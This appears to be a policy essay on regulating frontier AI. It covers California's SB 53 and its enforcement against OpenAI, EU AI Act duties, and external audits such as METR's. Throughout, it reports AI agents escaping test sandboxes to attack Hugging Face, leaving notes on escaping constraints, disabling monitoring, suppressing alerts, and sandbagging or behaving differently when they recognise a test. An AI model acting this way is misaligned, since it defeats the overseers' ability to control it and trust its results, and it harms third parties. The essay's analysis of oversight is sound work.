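The first prominent complaint under SB 53 concerned a developer's reading of its own framework. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had broken the law by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, without extra safeguards that the framework required. The group's founder, Tyler Johnston, called the alleged breach especially embarrassing given "how low the floor SB 53 sets". OpenAI said the criteria were ambiguous, according to Fortune (2026). The dispute turned partly on whether the model was autonomous enough to need the safeguards. The Midas Project argued that OpenAI could not show that it wasn't, since an older and weaker model already led benchmarks for autonomous tasks, and that OpenAI should have clarified any unclear rules before the release.

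The Midas Project's last point is strong, because OpenAI wrote the criteria and could have fixed them. But SB 53 doesn't require a developer to settle such questions with the state before a release. If they disagree afterwards, only the attorney general can sue for a penalty, and a court would have to interpret a document the developer wrote.

Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) summarises the state's complaint, alleging that about 700 of OpenAI's AI agents attacked Hugging Face over roughly two and a half days in July. OpenAI said that the models had bypassed controls meant to isolate them from the internet during a cybersecurity evaluation. Hugging Face concluded that they had been looking for answers to the test, and found that they had accessed five customer datasets.

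*California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that SB 53 did not cover the hack. Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote the law, called that a mistake. Nobody was reported hurt and the damage was far below $1 billion, so only the fourth kind of incident could apply. A lawyer could argue that the exception for tests should not apply, because the evaluation was designed to measure hacking, not to provoke deception of OpenAI. The state would still have to show that the models had deceived OpenAI and that their behaviour materially increased the risk of a catastrophe.

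In August several state attorneys general wrote to OpenAI saying it might have violated state and federal law, including consumer protection law. Their *MultiState Letter to OpenAI re Hugging Face* (2026) quotes accounts of earlier warning signs. In these accounts, one agent had left notes, apparently for future versions of itself, on how to escape OpenAI's internal constraints, and monitoring systems had been disconnected during earlier tests. OpenAI asked California for more regulation the same month, according to Fortune's *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (2026).

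California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, opened a formal investigation into OpenAI and served the company with a subpoena on 30 September (California Attorney General, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026). He sued the company on 16 November. The California Attorney General's *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026) accuses OpenAI of misleading and endangering the public by knowingly developing and testing advanced models without the necessary safeguards and monitoring.

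OpenAI replied that the lawsuit appeared to single it out over a problem that every major AI lab had identified. A spokesperson told Boone that the company's "extensive and transparent effort" since the hack included publishing technical and independent reports and strengthening its safeguards.

Bonta's complaint alleges that agents escaped OpenAI's control in tests on more than 80 occasions, by the company's own admission to his investigators, and that OpenAI had announced only 27 of these. If so, the public knew of about a third of them at most. Many of the others may have been minor, and SB 53 doesn't require developers to publish every incident. OpenAI may also have told the state about some of them in confidence. But the attorney general obtained the figure through an investigation that followed a public breach, which is a slow and uncertain way to learn about a hazard.

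Bonta sued under California's Unfair Competition Law and its public nuisance provisions, both much broader than SB 53. They don't depend on a catastrophic risk, and they let him ask a judge to order changes in how OpenAI works, while SB 53 provides only for fines. The fines he is seeking are small by comparison, at $2,500 per violation for each of the two OpenAI entities he sued. If a court counted one violation for each of 53 undisclosed incidents, the total would be

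53 × 2 × $2,500 = $265,000.

A court could count violations differently and reach a much larger sum. He also wants OpenAI to give up any profits from the alleged violations.

The complaint mentions a later discovery that comes closer to SB 53's definition of an incident. In October OpenAI reported that agents it was using internally had been able to suppress alerts and disable monitoring. If they did so by deceiving the company, and this materially increased the risk of a catastrophe, OpenAI had 15 days to notify the Office of Emergency Services. Incident reports are exempt from California's public records law, so outsiders can't use that law to check whether OpenAI sent one. From January 2027 the office must produce an annual report on the incidents it has reviewed, using only anonymised and aggregated information.

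## The European Union: broad risk assessment without prior approval

The European Union's AI Act covers more dangers than the American state laws and gives officials stronger powers to investigate them. A company that releases one of the most capable models in the EU must assess and reduce the model's risks. Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission, the EU's executive, has been able to demand the company's records, test the model and have it withdrawn. But as in California, the company can release the model without prior approval.

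### What the Act requires

The strictest duties fall on providers (usually the developers) of "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk". A systemic risk is one that comes specifically from the abilities of the most advanced models, could significantly affect the EU market and can spread widely. Under the European Union's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024), regulators presume that a model has those abilities if its training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations, a tenth of the threshold in the American state laws.

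Article 55 of the Act gives these providers four duties:

- evaluate the model with state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing;
- assess and reduce systemic risks from its development, release or use;
- report serious incidents without undue delay to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules;
- protect the model and its physical infrastructure from cyberattacks.

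Article 53 also requires providers to record how they trained and tested the model and what the evaluations found, and to give the AI Office these records on request. A provider must also notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model has crossed or will cross the threshold. This may be months before release, but the provider can release the model without waiting for a reply.

A company can show that it meets these duties by following a code of practice, which the Commission published in July 2025. The code's *Safety & Security Chapter* deals with systemic risk. Signing is voluntary, but a company that does not sign has the same legal duties and must show the Commission that it meets them in some other adequate way.

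### Which risks a signatory must assess

Every signatory must assess four risks before releasing a model:

- the model could help someone cause a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attack or accident;
- people could lose the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down the model;
- the model could enable large-scale, sophisticated cyberattacks;
- someone could use it to manipulate large populations or powerful decision-makers.

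The signatory must then look for other risks to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. The code gives examples to consider, including major accidents, the concentration of power, and risks to public mental health, privacy and economic security. It must also consider past incidents, near misses and relevant information from the AI Office.

The code covers several hazards that the American reviews leave out. A signatory would have to assess whether a model could help someone make a pathogen even if the model is poor at hacking, a risk the US federal test would miss. The code also covers cyberattacks that a person directs, which mostly fall outside the state laws' definition of catastrophic risk.

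The company has more room to exclude risks outside the four compulsory ones. It decides which of these are systemic, and a risk qualifies only if it is specific to the abilities of the most advanced models. For example, if a chatbot encourages suicidal users to harm themselves, the company must consider public mental health, but it could conclude that the risk isn't systemic because much weaker chatbots do the same harm. It must describe how it identified the risks in its report to the AI Office, so officials could at least see that it had considered the question.

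A signatory may proceed with a model only if it has determined that the risks are acceptable. Otherwise it must hold back, restrict or withdraw the model, add safeguards and assess it again. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, notes that the company must repeat this process until every identified risk is acceptable. New York's legislature removed a similar rule from the RAISE Act. Each signatory writes its own criteria for acceptable risk, and these could differ greatly between companies despite some shared requirements. For the four compulsory risks, each company must define measurable levels of danger, including at least one that the model has not reached, and leave a safety margin for errors in its tests.

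### What the model report contains and when it arrives

The company explains its decision in a model report. The report must justify the claim that the risks are acceptable and list foreseeable conditions under which that justification would no longer hold. It must also describe the safeguards and their limitations, and compare the risks with and without the safeguards.

The company must include all evaluation results relevant to understanding the risks. A company that ran a test five times and reported only the pass would break its commitment. The company must also supply at least five randomly chosen examples of the model's inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation, so officials can judge the results for themselves.

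Five examples are few if the dangerous behaviour is rare. Suppose that a model deceived its testers in 2% of runs. The chance that at least one of five random examples would show this is

1 − 0.98⁵ ≈ 9.6%.

With 100 examples it would be about 87%. The AI Office can ask for a larger sample, and the company must provide, without being asked, any run that materially helps to explain a risk. But the company decides which runs qualify, and an official who has seen five ordinary ones may have no reason to ask for more.

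The AI Office receives information in stages:

| Time | What the company sends |
|---|---|
| Within two weeks of learning that the model will cross the threshold | A notification |
| About a week before release, at the latest | Its framework for managing risk, if the AI Office does not already have it |
| By release | The full model report, or an interim one |
| Up to 15 business days late | The full report, if it sent an interim one |
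| Normally every six months | An updated report, if the model is among its most capable |

A company can use an interim report only if the AI Office considers the company to be acting in good faith. The interim report must contain the company's reasons for proceeding, but it can leave out the evaluation results. For three weeks after release, officials might therefore have the company's argument that the model is safe but not the test results that support it. Even a full report can arrive on the day of release.

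Officials see much more than the public does. The company must give the AI Office its full framework, and may redact the model report only where national security law requires it. That exception might matter for an American company whose model the NSA has tested, since the benchmark is classified. The company must publish only summaries, and only where publication is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks. It may remove details from these summaries that would weaken its safeguards or reveal sensitive commercial information.

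AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* calls the summaries a significant improvement, because several companies had published no safety framework. California gives the public a stronger right to a report on each new model, but its officials mostly rely on summaries too. The European system is better at getting unfavourable details to the regulator, if the company has recorded them.

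### External evaluation and its exceptions

A signatory must normally have both its own staff and qualified, independent evaluators test the model. It must give the independent evaluators enough time (the code suggests at least 20 business days in most cases) and suitable access, including to versions of the model with the fewest safeguards. It must also attach any available reports from these evaluators to its model report, as far as confidentiality agreements allow, so the AI Office could see a damaging result even if the company disagreed with it.

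One of two exceptions lets a company go without external evaluators if it searched early and could not find qualified ones, for example through a public call lasting 20 business days. It must then allow for the extra uncertainty when deciding whether the risks are acceptable. Interface, a think tank, had proposed a similar rule, with an exception only after a failed four-week search. Excusing companies after a failed search was a sensible compromise while few organisations could do the work, though a company might write a call that few evaluators would want to answer.

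The other exception is for a model that is about as safe as an earlier one, or safer. Its benchmark scores must be no higher than the earlier model's, within a negligible margin of error, and the company must know of no difference that would materially increase the risk. The company may disregard a minor increase in capability if the risk has not materially increased. Small increases could add up if a company compared each new model only with the one before it. Comparing each new model with the last one that outsiders tested would prevent that.

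### The Commission's powers since August 2026

Providers' duties began on 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them for another year. Anthropic agreed only in June 2026 to let the EU have access to its Mythos model, after months of requests, according to The Next Web. The Commission can now take these steps:

1. Request documents and information. Under Article 91, it can ask for the records that a provider has to keep and anything else it needs to assess compliance. It must explain the purpose, set a deadline and mention the possible fines.
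2. Evaluate the model. Article 92 allows this if the documents are insufficient to assess compliance, or to investigate a systemic risk, particularly after an alert from the Commission's scientific panel of independent experts. The Commission can appoint outside experts and demand access to the model, including its source code.
3. Require safeguards. Article 93 lets the Commission request measures to reduce a risk if its evaluation has raised a "serious and substantiated concern". It can also make a company's own offer of safeguards legally binding.
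4. Restrict the model's availability, or have the company withdraw or recall it, where this is "necessary and appropriate".
5. Impose a fine. The maximum under Article 101 is 3% of the company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

Although the Act calls the measures in steps 3 and 4 "requests", the Commission can fine a company that ignores them. A gap in Article 93 could slow the Commission down. The article lets it request measures to comply with Articles 53 and 54, but does not mention Article 55, which contains the main duties on systemic risk. The Commission apparently has to evaluate a model before it can request safeguards against a systemic risk. Article 93 does not require an evaluation before a request to restrict or withdraw a model.

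The Commission can impose the same maximum fine for supplying incorrect, incomplete or misleading information as for breaking the main rules, and it only has to show negligence. For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, the maximum would be €600 million, far above that for a violation of SB 53. A company remains responsible for what its lawyers leave out when they answer on its behalf.

This penalty most clearly covers answers to the Commission's requests. It less clearly covers a misleading model report that a company sends under the voluntary code, but a report that hid a serious risk could be evidence that the company had broken Article 55. The deterrent also depends on the chance of discovery. If a company would pay twice as much for a breach that it concealed and officials discovered as for one that it admitted, concealment would cost less on average whenever the chance of discovery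 was below 50%. The Commission can lower the fine for a company that admits a problem, which would make honesty more attractive.

### Agents that escaped during testing

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed breaches in which agents got out of their test environments. The Next Web reported that OpenAI's agents reached the internet through a previously unknown flaw in third-party software.

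These incidents involved two of the four compulsory risks, loss of control and cyberattacks. The code also requires companies to reduce the risk of a model escaping by running it in an isolated environment, and to report a serious cyberattack within five days of learning that their model was involved, even if nobody was hurt. On paper, the code covers the kind of event that SB 53 missed, but lawyers disagree about whether the AI Act applies to models during testing.

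Three provisions protect research:

- Article 2(6) excludes models that someone develops and puts into service solely for scientific research and development.
- Article 2(8) excludes research, testing and development that takes place before a model is on the market or in service. This exemption does not cover testing in real-world conditions.
- Article 3(63) leaves models out of the definition of "general-purpose AI model" while developers use them for research, development or prototyping before release.

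Either company would struggle to use the first exemption for a model it meant to sell, but the other two suit them better. Recital 25, which explains the purpose of the exemptions, extends the protection to research on commercial products. IAPP's *Top 10 operational impacts of the EU AI Act*, from an association of privacy professionals, likewise interprets the Act as regulating only models on the EU market. On this view, the companies were testing unreleased products, so the Act did not apply, regardless of how the tests went. Other laws, such as those against hacking, would still apply.

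Another argument for the exemption is practical. Developers have to provoke dangerous behaviour to study it, and they might run fewer such tests if each failure could lead to a fine. Herresthal's model, in which a company stops testing to avoid bad news, suggests that this concern is serious.

Several arguments support the opposite conclusion. The weakest is probably that the companies were testing in real-world conditions because the agents attacked real systems. The Act defines such testing as a trial of a system for its intended purpose outside a laboratory or simulation. OpenAI meant to keep its models isolated, and their escape doesn't turn the experiment into that kind of trial.

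A better argument against exemption depends on which models escaped, because the exemptions for testing end when a model goes on the market. The Next Web described one of OpenAI's two models as its "flagship". If that version was already on sale in the EU, OpenAI could not rely on the exemptions for it. The company might still rely on them for the other model, or for an experimental version different enough to count as a separate model.

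The Commission could also focus on the companies' risk assessments. Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, cites people who told Bloomberg that the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. Article 55 partly supports this, since it covers risks from a model's development as well as its release and use. But the duty falls on providers of general-purpose models, and Article 3(63) excludes models in pre-release research from that category. The two provisions are consistent if the duty to consider development takes full effect at release, when the company must account for dangers it created or discovered earlier.

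That reading would give the Commission a narrower but stronger case. Even if it couldn't punish a company for a failed test, it could require the test records once the model was on the market, because Article 53 mentions the testing process and its results. It could then ask whether the company had considered the escape before deciding that the released model was acceptably safe. A company that ignored such clear evidence would have trouble defending its assessment. The exemption would still leave a gap if the company never released the model.

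Internal use is different from testing. According to the European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024), a model with systemic risk can count as being on the market even if the company uses it only for internal processes. The Act may therefore apply more readily to the agents that OpenAI disclosed in October, which suppressed alerts inside the company, than to the ones that attacked Hugging Face. This would also depend on where OpenAI used them, since the Act covers a company's own use of an AI system only within the EU.

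### The Commission's inquiries up to December 2026

The Commission was in talks with OpenAI and Anthropic two days before its new powers began, according to Foo's *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*. By early September it had made its first reported requests for information, about cybersecurity, safety and copyright. Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts With AI Lab Security Requests* (2026) reports that the Commission did not name the recipients. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, said the Commission had not written to every provider because it was already in close contact with some of them.

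On 9 October the scientific panel held a special meeting about incidents in which developers had lost control of models. Virkkunen told the panel that the Commission had asked about security, including whether companies ran models in environments the models could not escape, according to Constantin's *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026). Five days later, Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) identified OpenAI and Anthropic as the subjects of an investigation. Both companies had volunteered documents, but the AI Office found these insufficient and sent formal requests. The Commission also wanted to know whether the agents had affected any organisations based in the EU.

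As of 6 December 2026, the Commission had not opened formal proceedings against either company. A Commission spokesperson said it had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the replies. Stanciuc reports that formal investigations could begin in December but might be delayed until January. The Commission has not ruled publicly on the research exemption, and no court has had reason to rule on it.

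### Whether a broad list makes up for late review

A broad list of hazards leaves fewer out, which makes it easier to defend the assumption that someone else will deal with the rest. The evidence about each listed hazard is no more reliable as a result. Whether the trade-off is worthwhile depends largely on how many dangers companies recognise and report.

Suppose that 100 models are each dangerous in one way, 40 because they are good at hacking and 60 for some other reason. If officials test only for hacking and find nine in ten of the dangerous hackers, they will identify 36 models. If officials instead rely on companies to assess every hazard, they will do better as long as companies report more than 36% of the dangers. Using both methods would be better still. If companies reported half of the dangers that the hacking test missed, officials would learn about

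36 + (64 × 0.5) = 68 models.

Nobody knows what share of their systems' dangers companies report. The fines and the duties to include all relevant results and use outside evaluators should raise that share. But fines won't reveal a danger that a company misses because it never tested for it.

Late review is also more dangerous for some hazards than for others. A campaign to manipulate voters may build up over months, which could give the Commission time to restrict the model. But if a model helps someone design a pathogen in the first week after its release, withdrawing it a week later is too late to prevent that.

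The AI Office also needs enough staff to read what it receives. The chairs who led the drafting of the safety chapter assumed that only 5 to 15 companies would have systemic-risk duties, and recommended expanding the office's safety unit to 100 staff. If 15 companies each released four models a year, the office would receive 60 reports, more than one a week, not counting updates. The chairs warned that hundreds of models might soon exceed the computing threshold, and urged the Commission to stay focused on the most advanced ones.

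Officials may also hesitate to use their powers against American companies. The Next Web notes that President Trump threatened "substantial" tariffs after the EU fined Google $1 billion in July under a different law. The Commission would face the same pressure if it had to approve models in advance, but it could then hold back a release by waiting for better evidence. Without that approval step, it has to take visible action to stop one.

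The Commission could reduce its dependence on companies' reports without a new law. Article 92 lets it evaluate a model to investigate a systemic risk, and mentions an alert from the scientific panel only as a particular reason to do so. The Commission could probably use this power to examine some models soon after release, focusing on the hazards for which the company's evidence was weakest.

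## Independent assessors: checking what the developer has not shown

The European Commission can test a released model, but much of what a reviewer needs to know is in the developer's records or known only to its staff. External assessors are people or organizations outside the developer that examine its models, records or practices. They can look for information that the developer has not volunteered or has overlooked. Some see only the model, while others read internal documents, interview employees or work in the company's offices, usually after promising to keep most of what they learn secret.

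### Why testing a finished model is not enough

Testing a finished model shows how that version behaves under test conditions, but not how training produced the behaviour. Charnock and colleagues cite research on OpenAI's o3 model, which found that the model's mentions of being evaluated rose from 2% of the time early in one stage of training to over 20% later. Signs of scheming can also grow during training and then disappear from the model's written reasoning, so the final version looks harmless. To discover this, an assessor needs earlier versions of the model or records of how they behaved.

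The safety of internal use depends on what the company lets its agents do and on whether anyone acts on the alerts from its monitoring systems. An assessor cannot learn either of these from the public model. An assessor also cannot find out whether a thief could copy a model's weights by sending it prompts.

Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, use the term "abstraction error" for judging a whole company by one part of it. They describe four ways to make this mistake:

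- The auditor examines the best-known product and misses a riskier internal model, or one the company adapted for a particular customer.
- The company changes a filter, a tool or the model's standing instructions after the audit, so people use a different system from the one the auditor tested.
- Each component is safe alone, but the combination is not. A model may refuse a harmful request in one chat and still help when software divides the job into many small steps.
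- The public product has strong security, while the servers that store the model's weights do not.

### Four levels of assurance

Brundage and colleagues propose that auditors state how much confidence each audit can support. Their scheme has four levels, each giving auditors more access than the one before.

| Level | Length | Main access | Example of a conclusion | What the auditor could miss |
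|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Limited | Weeks to a few months | Several versions of one system, with safeguards on and off; some internal information | Three weeks of testing found no evidence that the system can reliably help with novel cyberattacks | Abilities that take skill to draw out; gaps between policy and practice; any deliberate concealment |
| 2. Moderate | Months at least | Some access to the model's internal workings; samples of training and testing logs; unredacted safety cases; staff interviews | The auditor reproduced the company's own tests and confirmed that it followed its release procedure | Problems in records outside the sample; secret training runs; sophisticated fraud |
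| 3. High | Several years | Every model, the training data, and the right to examine any decision | No undisclosed training run exceeded an agreed size | Deception that compromises the monitoring itself |
| 4. Very high | Continuous | Tamper-evident records across all hardware; short-notice inspections; several independent teams | The company kept to agreed restrictions, even allowing for attempts to evade them | Entirely new methods of evasion |

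At level 1 the auditor largely takes the company's word for anything outside the tests. An auditor at level 2 can catch a company that reports only its favourable results, because the auditor sees some of the logs and repeats some of the tests. The catch rate depends on the sample. Suppose that a company misreported three of its 100 internal tests and the auditor repeated 20 chosen at random. The chance of picking at least one of the three is

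1 − (80 × 79 × 78) / (100 × 99 × 98) ≈ 49%.

Brundage and colleagues estimate, with great uncertainty, that a level 1 audit would cost $300,000 to $600,000 and a level 2 audit $1 million or more. The top two levels could cost several million dollars a year. In January 2026, they considered level 1 achievable and expected level 2 to be achievable by mid-year. They thought level 3 might not be ready before 2027, even with heavy investment. They recommend level 1 for frontier AI in general and level 2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies.

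Several of the people who wrote the paper work for organisations that assess AI models, so they have a professional interest in more auditing. But they say openly what the cheaper audits miss, which is the most useful part of the scheme for a regulator. The external tests in the EU's code of practice are closest to level 1. They don't examine whether the company has other dangerous models, so a regulator can't treat them as proof that it has none.

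### Working inside the company

In an embedded assessment, outsiders work at the developer with access similar to its own safety staff's. Charnock and colleagues describe two pilots, both involving METR, a research nonprofit that studies catastrophic risks from AI. In March 2026 one METR employee spent three weeks at Anthropic trying to defeat some of the systems that monitor its internal agents, and found several vulnerabilities the company hadn't known about. METR described one as "highly non-obvious" to anyone who didn't know Anthropic's infrastructure. Anthropic fixed another within a day of hearing about it.

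The second pilot followed the attack on Hugging Face. METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI investigating how its agents had behaved. They had planned to stay two days but needed longer to ask how OpenAI had compiled its data and to obtain a fuller set of transcripts. They still couldn't question the model involved or directly examine the relevant infrastructure data. They had so much material that they left much of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable.

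Being inside mainly helps with the second question. An assessor who reads that staff review every alert can ask to see yesterday's alerts and ask the person on duty what happened to them. An outsider can request the same things by email, but the company decides what to send, and the outsider may not know enough about its systems to ask. Assessors already in place can also start work soon after an incident, without first negotiating a contract.

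Independent assessments have drawbacks for both developers and assessors. Assessors may overhear trade secrets or see systems unrelated to their work. Companies can limit this by providing company laptops, restricting what assessors take away and requiring a waiting period before they join a competitor. Legal risk is harder to remove. An American court once ordered the bank Capital One to hand over a consultant's report on a data breach, and an AI developer might fear that a candid report would end up in a lawsuit. As long as assessments are voluntary, a company can avoid that risk by refusing them. Few organisations are qualified to do the work, and sending people to one developer leaves fewer to test other models.

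Assessors can also cause incidents themselves. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, gave AI agents internet access during a test of their hacking abilities, and some of them acted against real people. *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) reports that AISI paused its riskiest cyber tests and by October had tightened controls enough to resume most evaluations.

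Charnock and colleagues recommend that assessors have a continuous presence at the company and publish detailed reports at least every quarter. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission keeps at least two resident inspectors at each American nuclear plant. Continuous access would let assessors check that repairs still work after the company changes its systems. But people who share an office for years may become reluctant to criticise one another, so assessors who don't work at the company could review the findings.

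The chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI have both promised to host embedded assessors. But if an assessor reports a serious problem only to the company, the regulator may not learn of it. Charnock and colleagues suggest that assessors take findings first to a senior employee responsible for safety, then to the board if necessary, and in particularly serious cases to a government body. They accept that companies may resist reporting to government while participation is voluntary. If a public body wanted to base a decision on an assessor's work, the agreement or the law would need to give the assessor the right to contact that body.

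### Factual assurances in the GPT-5 evaluation

Assessors with less access can ask the developer to confirm the facts their conclusions depend on. METR did this in 2025, when it spent three weeks evaluating GPT-5 before release. OpenAI gave METR the background information it requested and let it read the model's written reasoning in some of the tests.

According to OpenAI's system card, its published report on the model, METR tentatively concluded that GPT-5 was unlikely to:

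- make AI researchers more than ten times faster;
- significantly mislead researchers about its abilities, or sabotage AI development;
- copy itself and keep running outside human control.

METR thought these conclusions would probably hold for somewhat more capable models too. It had found that GPT-5 succeeded about half the time on software tasks that take a skilled person roughly two and a quarter hours. It had also used another AI model to search 789 test runs for sandbagging, where a model deliberately performs badly, and found no clear evidence of it.

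A model that had learned to hide its intentions could have produced the same results. METR therefore sent OpenAI a list of assumptions to confirm or correct. The system card summarises some of the answers:

| What METR needed to assume | What OpenAI told it |
|---|---|
| Training had not given the model a reason to hide relevant information | OpenAI had not artificially suppressed relevant abilities or directly trained the model to hide misaligned reasoning |
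| The model was not much better at sandbagging or sabotage than earlier models | Its measured abilities fitted the trend in computing power, and OpenAI had no particular reason to think its reasoning was harder to monitor |
| METR's results agreed with OpenAI's own evidence | OpenAI knew of no evidence that directly contradicted them, and of no technique or internal tool that drastically improved performance |

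Each answer supports a particular step in the argument. If OpenAI had punished the model during training for writing about deception, the lack of such writing would have been weak evidence of honesty. If OpenAI had a tool that made the model far more capable, METR's measurement would have been too low. METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) says the answers made METR more confident that the results were not misleading.

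Readers had to rely on a summary of the answers. METR's Lucas Sato wrote that the public version of its report left out some details and wording of the checklist, some longer extracts from the model's reasoning, and some context about an interim report. Sato said none of these redactions affected METR's conclusions.

Some of the assurances covered only what OpenAI knew. A company can truthfully say it has no evidence against a result even if nobody there has looked for any. The American nuclear regulator's two-day reporting rule has a similar weakness. An assessor can reduce the problem by also asking what the company did to find out. In its later list for Anthropic, METR asked whether the company had run monitoring that should have detected sandbagging.

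METR also pointed out that it had not taken rigorous precautions against sandbagging, so a sufficiently capable model could have undermined the tests. If METR had found a serious risk from internal use or theft of the model, the best time to act would already have passed, because OpenAI had the model before METR did. METR tried to allow for this by asking whether its conclusions would also hold for the next improvement.

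In November 2025 METR used a similar list to evaluate GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, a coding model, and added questions about internal use. OpenAI replied that it did not rely on the model for critical safety work or let it perform security-critical functions without some human oversight. METR said it had not independently verified the answers and had assumed they were true.

### Outside review of redactions in Anthropic's sabotage report

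A developer can also show an assessor the passages it plans to remove from a public document and let the assessor comment on whether the removals are justified. Anthropic tried this with *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025), which concluded that the risk of sabotage from the company's models was very low but not fully negligible. Sabotage here means harmful actions that a model takes on its own initiative and that contribute to a later catastrophe.

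METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) describes what Anthropic shared. METR received the report with and without redactions, a draft review by an internal Anthropic team, and unredacted samples of data from earlier alignment tests. It also received answers to a checklist of ten assumptions. METR judged the redactions by asking:

1. What kind of information did Anthropic remove, and how much?
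2. Did METR agree with the reasons Anthropic gave publicly?
3. Did the redactions strike a reasonable balance between the company's interests and the public's?
4. Did any of the removed information bear on METR's disagreements with the report?

The redactions were fairly small and concerned how Anthropic filtered its training data, how it trained its models, how successive models differed and the state of its internal research. Anthropic marked each redaction where it occurred, and METR agreed that publishing the information could have helped competitors or people who wanted to misuse the models.

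Two of the removed items did affect METR's assessment. One was an estimate of how much more effective computing power Anthropic had used for Claude Opus 4 than for an earlier model, and the other concerned the differences between Opus 4 and Opus 4.1. METR thought the redactions were appropriate but asked Anthropic to summarise the material. The final report disclosed that Anthropic had given METR the computing estimate, but did not publish the figure. Readers could therefore learn which hidden facts supported the conclusion and that an outsider had seen them, although METR had not been able to verify the estimate directly.

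Anthropic had first indicated that training had put negligible pressure on what the model wrote in its reasoning. When METR asked for more detail during the review, Anthropic investigated, found evidence that the pressure may not have been negligible, and revised parts of the report. The correction was important because Anthropic's argument relied partly on the model being unable to hide its reasoning on complex tasks. METR still agreed that the risk was very low, mainly because the model's abilities were limited and because of experience with earlier models.

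Anthropic may not have checked carefully enough before answering, and nothing in METR's account suggests that the company meant to mislead it. METR found the problem by asking a follow-up question, which takes little effort but requires an assessor who knows which answers matter most.

METR had also wanted to interview employees who had not seen the company's answers. Anthropic asked for volunteers and let METR contact other staff privately, but METR had managed only one interview by the time it published. It noticed no substantial inconsistencies. Suppose that one in ten of the relevant employees knew something that contradicted an answer. A single interview would have a 10% chance of finding such a person, while 20 interviews would have a chance of

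1 − 0.9²⁰ ≈ 88%.

This assumes that METR picked people at random and that they spoke freely. Volunteers may not be typical, and an employee who knows something awkward may be less likely to come forward.

Anthropic and METR repeated the exercise in 2026. METR (2026) published its reviews of two versions of a report on Claude Opus 4.6 and explained how the reviews differed, so readers could see what changed after METR gave the company its criticisms. METR (2026) again judged the redactions on four criteria. In May, METR (2026) reviewed another Anthropic report's section on the risks of automating AI research.

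### Who chooses, pays and publishes

A developer that chooses its own assessor can pick a lenient one, and an assessor that hopes to be invited back has a reason to soften its criticism. Payment adds to that pressure. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) says the company offers to pay all its external assessors, that some decline, and that payment never depends on the results. METR takes no payment for its risk assessments, according to METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*, but companies have given it access to models and free use of them. That access may be worth more than a fee to an organisation that studies frontier models.

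Brundage and colleagues recommend that auditors disclose their financial ties, work under standard terms and wait for a set period before moving to or from an AI company. At level 3 and above, someone other than the developer would have to fund the audit. They also propose accrediting auditors and creating a body to oversee them, like the one that supervises American accounting firms. A developer could still look for the most agreeable accredited auditor. A regulator could prevent this by assigning the auditor and charging the developer a standard fee. Illinois's audit law lets the developer choose its auditor.

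The developer can also control how much time the assessor has. When METR evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, it first received a version of the model on 4 November 2025 and answers to the most critical questions on 10 November. On 12 November, OpenAI told METR that a bug might have affected the final version and that METR should ideally repeat the tests. METR sent OpenAI a preliminary report on 14 November. A contract could require a minimum testing period that restarts whenever the developer replaces the model or discovers a similar fault.

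Control over publication is probably the most serious problem for outside readers. Under contract terms that OpenAI has published in excerpt, assessors must get written approval before publishing their research, and results from an unreleased model count as OpenAI's confidential information. METR said it had an informal understanding that OpenAI would check only for confidential material, and that it had not changed any conclusions as a result. But it acknowledged that OpenAI could legally have blocked conclusions based on non-public information, so it warned readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight.

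Some later agreements have given assessors more freedom to publish. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI had no right to approve METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, although METR still did not consider the project a source of robust accountability. But when METR (2026) evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol in June, OpenAI again had to approve what METR published, even though METR by then had access to a version without the usual safeguards and to the model's raw reasoning.

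Charnock and colleagues would let developers redact sensitive information but not findings that are merely unfavourable. The assessor would control the rest of the text and say whether any redaction affected its conclusions. They also mention a compromise that would let a developer withdraw before publication, in which case the public would see only the dates and purpose of the review. This might persuade reluctant companies to take part, but if companies withdrew mainly after bad results, the published reports would make the industry look safer than it is.

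An assessor can look for mistaken assurances by checking the developer's answers against logs and interviewing staff who did not write those answers. Brundage and colleagues add that if a company refuses access without a good reason, auditors should draw an adverse inference, as financial auditors do. A regulator could also make a named person responsible for the answers, as Britain's Automated Vehicles Act allows.

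### When a model recognises the test

Even an honest developer may not know how its model behaves when nobody is testing it. In 2025 METR found that GPT-5 sometimes reasoned about being tested and changed its approach to suit the kind of evaluation, and in one run it identified the exact task. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, found that GPT-5 mentioned evaluation less often in the runs where it acted covertly. This is a correlation, but it suggests that the model behaved somewhat better when it treated the situation as a test.

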